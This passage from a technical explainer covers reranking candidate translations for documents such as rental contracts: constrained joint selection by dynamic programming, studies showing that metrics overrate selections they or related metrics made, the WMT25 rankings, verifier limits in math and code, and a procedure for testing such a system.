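Zᵢ(w) is the combined weight of all versions of the first i sentences that use at most w words. The program fills in the table, draws a version of the last sentence with probability equal to its share of the total, subtracts its words from the limit, and works backwards to the first sentence. For the contract, this takes the same 128,000 updates as finding the best document. To enforce the term rule, the program builds one table for "tenant" and one for "lessee", then draws one of the terms with probability proportional to its table's total.

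In the three-sentence example with only the 60-word limit, 17 of the 27 combinations fit. At λ = 1, the program returns the best combination (a, b, c) 47% of the time and one of the best three 82% of the time. For rules that dynamic programming can't handle, the system can make a soft choice from a shortlist of permitted documents. The shortlist must be varied, or the choice will make little difference.

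Capping how much selection can raise the probability of a whole document would remove most of the benefit of joint selection. Suppose selection can make no version of the contract more than 16 times likelier. If sentence scores are independent and normal, the expected gain is then at most about 9 standard deviations of a single sentence's score, compared with 35 for choosing the best of 16 candidates for each sentence. Rules such as pessimistic sampling therefore suit single sentences or complete responses better than assembled documents.

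Sampling fewer candidates makes hard constraints harder to satisfy, because a smaller pool is more likely to contain no permitted version of its sentence. One solution is to sample 16 candidates for each sentence but let the system choose from only a random eight at first. It adds the others only where no permitted document exists without them.

Tuning also takes more work for documents. When a system selects from one pool, a judge can rate every candidate once and the developer can reuse the ratings to test any n or λ. Nobody can rate 1.2 × 10²⁴ contracts in advance, and each new setting may produce a contract that no judge has read. The developer therefore has to run the joint selection and have the results judged at each setting, so it makes sense to compare three or four widely spaced values of λ instead of searching for the exact optimum.

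## What independent judges find after reranking

A selected text's proxy reward is weak evidence of its quality, because the system picked the text for having a high reward, so someone or something else has to judge it. Translation researchers have been using human raters for this the longest. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, cite several early studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which people preferred reranked translations to ordinary ones. Their own experiment used a stronger translation model and got a different result.

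### How metrics overrate each other's choices

Kovacs and colleagues sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and used each of many *metrics* (programs that score translations) to select one. Some, such as MetricX-QE and CometKiwi, are quality estimation models. Others, such as MetricX and XCOMET, need a reference translation, so the researchers used them for minimum Bayes risk decoding, with the other candidates as references. The baseline was *greedy decoding*, in which the model takes the most likely token at each step.

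These are some of the average scores:

| Selected by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 17.6 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 76.7 | 19.9 |

As expected, selections scored highest on the metric used to choose them, but they also scored high on related metrics. Selecting with CometKiwi raised the XCOMET-XXL score by 4.3 points. The score on BLEURT, a learned metric from another family, fell slightly, and BLEU fell a lot. A researcher who selected with CometKiwi would therefore report a clear improvement if they evaluated with XCOMET, but a small loss if they used BLEURT.

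Human raters then judged translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. They marked every error, and each error added penalty points according to its type and severity, up to a total of 25. One rater scored all versions of a given segment, so a strict rater affected every method equally.

Selecting with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it did significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English, although other learned metrics had rated the same selections significantly better than greedy translations. The raters also found more errors in CometKiwi's selections than in greedy translations for all seven types of text in the German and Chinese tests.

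The penalty points for Chinese user reviews translated into English show what went wrong:

| Selected by | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MetricX | 2.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 2.62 |
| Ensemble of metrics | 1.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

Reranking with MetricX halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors. In one example, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 10 points for inaccuracy.

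Kovacs and colleagues suggest that reranking used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that modern language models already write fluently. They also point out that minimum Bayes risk decoding with a metric like MetricX does not use the source text, so a misreading shared by many candidates gets a high score.

### What the ensemble changed

The ensemble in the last row ranks the candidates by each of about ten metrics, from learned models to simple counts of shared words, and selects the one with the best average rank. It was the best method overall, significantly better than greedy decoding, and came first in five of the six language pairs. In the stock example, one of its metrics, COMET22, gave the wrong translation a low score, which probably helped keep the ensemble from choosing it.

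In the German and Chinese tests, the ensemble had fewer total errors than greedy decoding for five of the seven types of text but more for both collections of news. It had fewer accuracy errors for only four of the seven. A similar ensemble without the word-counting metrics had fewer total errors than the full one for five of the seven, so these results don't show that ensembles work because they combine such different metrics.

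Kovacs and colleagues also measured how well each metric's ranking agreed with the raters', using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For English to German, it was 0.05 for MetricX-QE, 0.08 for CometKiwi23-XXL, and 0.14 for the average of three metrics. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.29, 0.26 and 0.35. Most of the translations compared had already been ranked first by some metric, so they are a biased sample of the pool, though they are also the ones a reranker has to choose among correctly.

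The experiment used one translation model and one rater per translation, and the metrics scored short segments instead of whole documents. A weaker translation model might still gain from a single metric, as the older studies found.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, use the term *metric interference* for the problem of developing and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. They found that filtering training data with a metric also causes interference, and that interference strongly distorts the scores of individual translations, even under metrics that nobody optimised directly. Using different metrics for selection and evaluation is therefore not enough if both were trained on similar data.

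### WMT25 before and after the human ratings

The WMT25 competition published an automatic ranking in the summer of 2025 and the official human ranking in November. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank. For most language pairs, it combined two scores from language models asked to judge the translations with three from the learned metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. The organisers included the language-model judges partly to reduce this bias, although some teams had used the same judging method as a reward in training.

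Tan and Monz (2025) describe one of the simplest reranking systems, Kaze-MT, in *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*. They entered it for Japanese to Chinese. It sampled 512 translations of each paragraph from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, without further training. Three quality estimation models ranked the translations, and the system returned the one with the best average rank. The automatic ranking placed Kaze-MT fourth of 41 systems, ahead of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3, but human raters scored it below all three. Tan and Monz acknowledge that two of their three quality estimation models were closely related to metrics used in the automatic ranking.

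People rated 18 of the machine systems for this language pair, and according to Kocmi and colleagues, eight of those used quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. The table gives their places among the 18 and two of the five automatic scores, which Tan and Monz reprint:

| System | Automatic place | Human place | CometKiwi-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algharb | 5 | 2 | 0.547 | 84.1 |
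| Wenyiil | 7 | 6 | 0.555 | 81.9 |
| CommandA-WMT | 8 | 7 | 0.558 | 79.7 |
| Kaze-MT | 4 | 9 | 0.569 | 81.8 |
| In2x | 2 | 11 | 0.624 | 77.7 |
| NTTSU | 9 | 14 | 0.563 | 74.8 |
| Yolu | 14 | 15 | 0.578 | 73.6 |
| Laniqo | 16 | 18 | 0.579 | 62.1 |

These eight fell by two places on average, and the other ten rose by nearly two. The order by CometKiwi score is almost the reverse of the human order. Laniqo had the second-highest CometKiwi score of all 41 systems, but the human raters put it last. GPT-4.1's order matches the human order except that it swaps Kaze-MT and CommandA-WMT. A language-model judge was therefore a much better check on these rerankers than a learned metric, though eight systems in one language pair are a small sample.

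The pattern was weaker elsewhere. For English to Chinese, the seven reranking systems that people rated fell only about one place on average, and Algharb rose from fourth to first, which shows that a system can rerank and still translate excellently.

If a system ranks lower with human judges than on automatic scores, the scores overrated it compared with its rivals, but this doesn't show that reranking made it worse. Nobody submitted Kaze-MT's underlying model without reranking, and its plain translations might have placed far lower. The systems also differ in size and training, and optimising for a metric during training can inflate automatic scores just as reranking can. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic ranking but not the human one, was trained with a version of XCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards.

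### The nearest thing to a controlled comparison

Cohere's language model Command A entered the competition in two forms. The organisers prompted the plain model. Cohere's own entry, CommandA-WMT, added preference training, translation in several reasoning steps, and minimum Bayes risk decoding over 20 candidates, mainly with MetricX. Kocmi and colleagues report human ratings of both forms for eight language pairs. The table omits Maasai because nearly all machine output for it was unusable. Scores run from 0 to 100, except for Korean, where they are negative penalty points.

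| Language pair | Automatic rank, plain (lower is better) | Automatic rank, adapted | Human score, plain | Human score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
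| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The automatic rank improved for all seven. The human score improved for five, usually by a few points, but fell slightly for German and sharply for Egyptian Arabic. Because the adapted system differs in three ways, we can't say how much of any change came from reranking.

Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and this probably explains the collapse. They add that quality estimation metrics would probably miss this error, since the metrics usually don't take the target language as an input. Wenyiil and Algharb came second and third for this pair on the automatic ranking but received human scores of 1.4 and 3.2 out of 100. A hard constraint on the language variety, checked by a program or model, would have directly addressed this fault, which reranking by quality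 estimation metrics could not fix.

Human ratings have faults too. When two raters scored the same English-to-Chinese translations, their scores correlated at only 0.23. For Serbian, some raters marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin script instead of the Cyrillic one, and their scores for such texts ranged from 10 to 90. When a researcher with translation experience later rated 40 of the Serbian documents again, Claude 4's average fell from 85.9 to 63.2, while the human translation's stayed at about 87. Differences of a point or two between systems therefore mean little, and raters need to know in advance how to score a text that breaks a rule.

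### Gains on whole documents

Mrozinski and colleagues also measured how the gain from document reranking grows with the number of candidates. Their best learned method, which scored overlapping windows of sentences with Comet-Kiwi, raised the average BLEURT-20 score by 2.00 points with two candidates and by 5.09 with 32. On the longest documents, with 512 to 1,024 source tokens, the gain with 32 candidates was 2.34 points.

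Some of this could be metric interference, because BLEURT and Comet-Kiwi were both trained on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. But when Kovacs and colleagues used the 2022 version of CometKiwi to select from 128 candidates, the BLEURT score fell from 77.3 to 76.8. The overlap was evidently not enough to raise BLEURT by itself, so a gain of five points is unlikely to be all interference. This is only a rough check, because Kovacs and colleagues compared their selections with greedy translations from a strong model, and Mrozinski and colleagues used other models, languages and text lengths.

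The BLEURT gain also grows less than ordinary noise would predict. If scores are normally distributed, the best of two candidates scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 32 scores 2.07 above, or 3.7 times as much. The gain should therefore grow from 2.00 points to about 7.3, assuming that the baseline is an average candidate, but it reaches only 5.09. This suggests that the last steps of selection improved quality less per point of proxy reward than the first, although a ceiling on quality would have the same effect.

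Reranking whole documents probably improves them, but BLEURT scores aren't enough to determine by how much. The gain is smaller on long texts, so reranking may help less with contracts, which often run to more than 1,024 tokens.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a known answer or a set of tests can replace the human judge. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was right, and used it to choose among 100 sampled solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model with this verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution. Accuracy rose with pools of up to 400 solutions and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of decline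 with a gold reward model a year later.

An exact check removes this limit. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs, and counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the project's tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs on the first attempt and 56% within 250.

Tests can be incomplete, however. In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed a more thorough set. For example, if a weak model writes a correct program 20% of the time and the tests accept 10% of its wrong ones, then 20 correct programs and 8 wrong ones pass out of 100 attempts. Sampling until a program passes then gives a correct one 71% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time does better with one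 attempt and no tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and that the best number of attempts can be very small if a wrong program does more harm than no program.

More recent experiments have found the same gap between the best solution in a pool and the one a learned verifier selects. In Yue and Qu's 2026 geometry test, the verifier's top choices achieved only 29% of the possible gain over a random solution. Results also vary widely with the reward model. In 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, best-of-n raised accuracy with one reward model and lowered it with another on the same problems.

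Checking a final answer does not verify the reasoning behind it. In the geometry test, GPT-5.4 rejected the reasoning behind most of the correct answers it examined. A contract has no answer key, but people can substitute for one on a small scale by rating every candidate in a few dozen pools. The developer can then calculate what share of the possible gain the reward model achieves for individual sentences.

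### A test procedure

The results above suggest how to test a system like the one for rental contracts:

1. Sample the candidate pools once and save them. Every method then selects from the same texts, so a difference in results can't come from luck in sampling. The test contracts should include long and difficult ones, and none that the developer used for tuning.
2. Vary n. Smaller pools can be random subsets of the saved ones, with the joint selection run again on each. Values such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 are enough to see the shape of the curve.
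3. Run two baselines, a greedy translation and a *random feasible* document, which is one drawn at random from all the combinations that meet the hard constraints.
4. Rate the selections with at least one held-out judge from a different family. If the reward model is a learned translation metric, a language model told about the target language and the rules is a better choice than a second metric.
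5. Plot the proxy reward and the held-out ratings against n on the same chart, each as a gain over the random feasible baseline in standard deviations.
6. Have people rate a random sample of the selected contracts, without knowing which method produced them, and also read the ones with the highest proxy rewards.
7. Report broken rules and abstentions separately from quality.

If both lines in the fifth step rise, a larger pool is worth generating. If the proxy line rises while the independent judge's line stays flat, the extra candidates are wasted, and if the independent judge's line falls, they are harmful. Agreement between the lines is reassuring only if the two judges don't share the same faults, so the human ratings matter even when both lines rise.

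The random feasible baseline separates the effect of the reward model from the effect of the rules. In the example with three sentences and a 60-word limit, a random document scores 17.67 points on average without the limit and 15.94 with it, so the limit lowers the average by 1.73. The best permitted document scores 20, so selection gains 4.06 points over a random permitted one. Comparing the selected document with an unrestricted random one would show a gain of only 2.33 and make the reward model look much less useful than it is. Under a word limit, we can produce the random feasible baseline by setting λ to zero in the dynamic program that samples whole documents, because every permitted document then has the same weight.

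As in the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, the same human rater should score all versions of a text, and accuracy should have its own score, because a gain in fluency can hide a loss of accuracy in the total. Having a second rater score some of the texts shows how much people agree. The number of comparisons has to be fairly large, since a 55% preference for the reranked version in 400 comparisons without ties is only just distinguishable from chance.

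Reading the highest-scoring contracts can reveal faults that an average over a random sample misses. A fault that affects one contract in 200 may be common among the top scorers if it raises the reward model's score. Contracts on which the automatic judges disagree are also worth reading. Kocmi and colleagues sorted the WMT25 systems' translations of each paragraph into ten equal groups by each metric's scores. For 24% of the translations, two metrics differed by six groups or more.

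A developer can also plant errors of a known kind. When Kocmi and colleagues removed the last quarter of each human translation, the average CometKiwi score fell from 0.55 to 0.45. A reward model that penalizes such a large omission may still give a high score to a sentence that has lost only the word "not". To test this, the developer can delete the negation from 100 correct sentences and count how often the reward model scores the correct version higher, and how often the final system returns the altered version when both are in the pool.

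Abstentions need their own column because they can raise the average quality of the remaining texts. Suppose one system translates 100 contracts with an average rating of 80. Another translates 90 of them with an average of 82 and sends the other 10 to a human translator. If it would have averaged 62 on those 10, the two systems translate equally well, and the second has a higher average only because it skipped the hard cases. The number of abstentions also changes with the pool size n. In the safety-filter experiment, for example, larger pools left far fewer prompts without a response. Quality can then be compared across pool sizes only on the contracts that the system completed at every size.

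There should be separate counts of broken rules for those that a program checks and those that a model estimates. The first count should be zero, and any other result means there is a bug. People have to make the second count by reading the contracts, since the filter has already accepted every text that the system returns. If the system may relax a rule when no combination fits, contracts with a relaxed rule belong in a third count, with the size of each excess.
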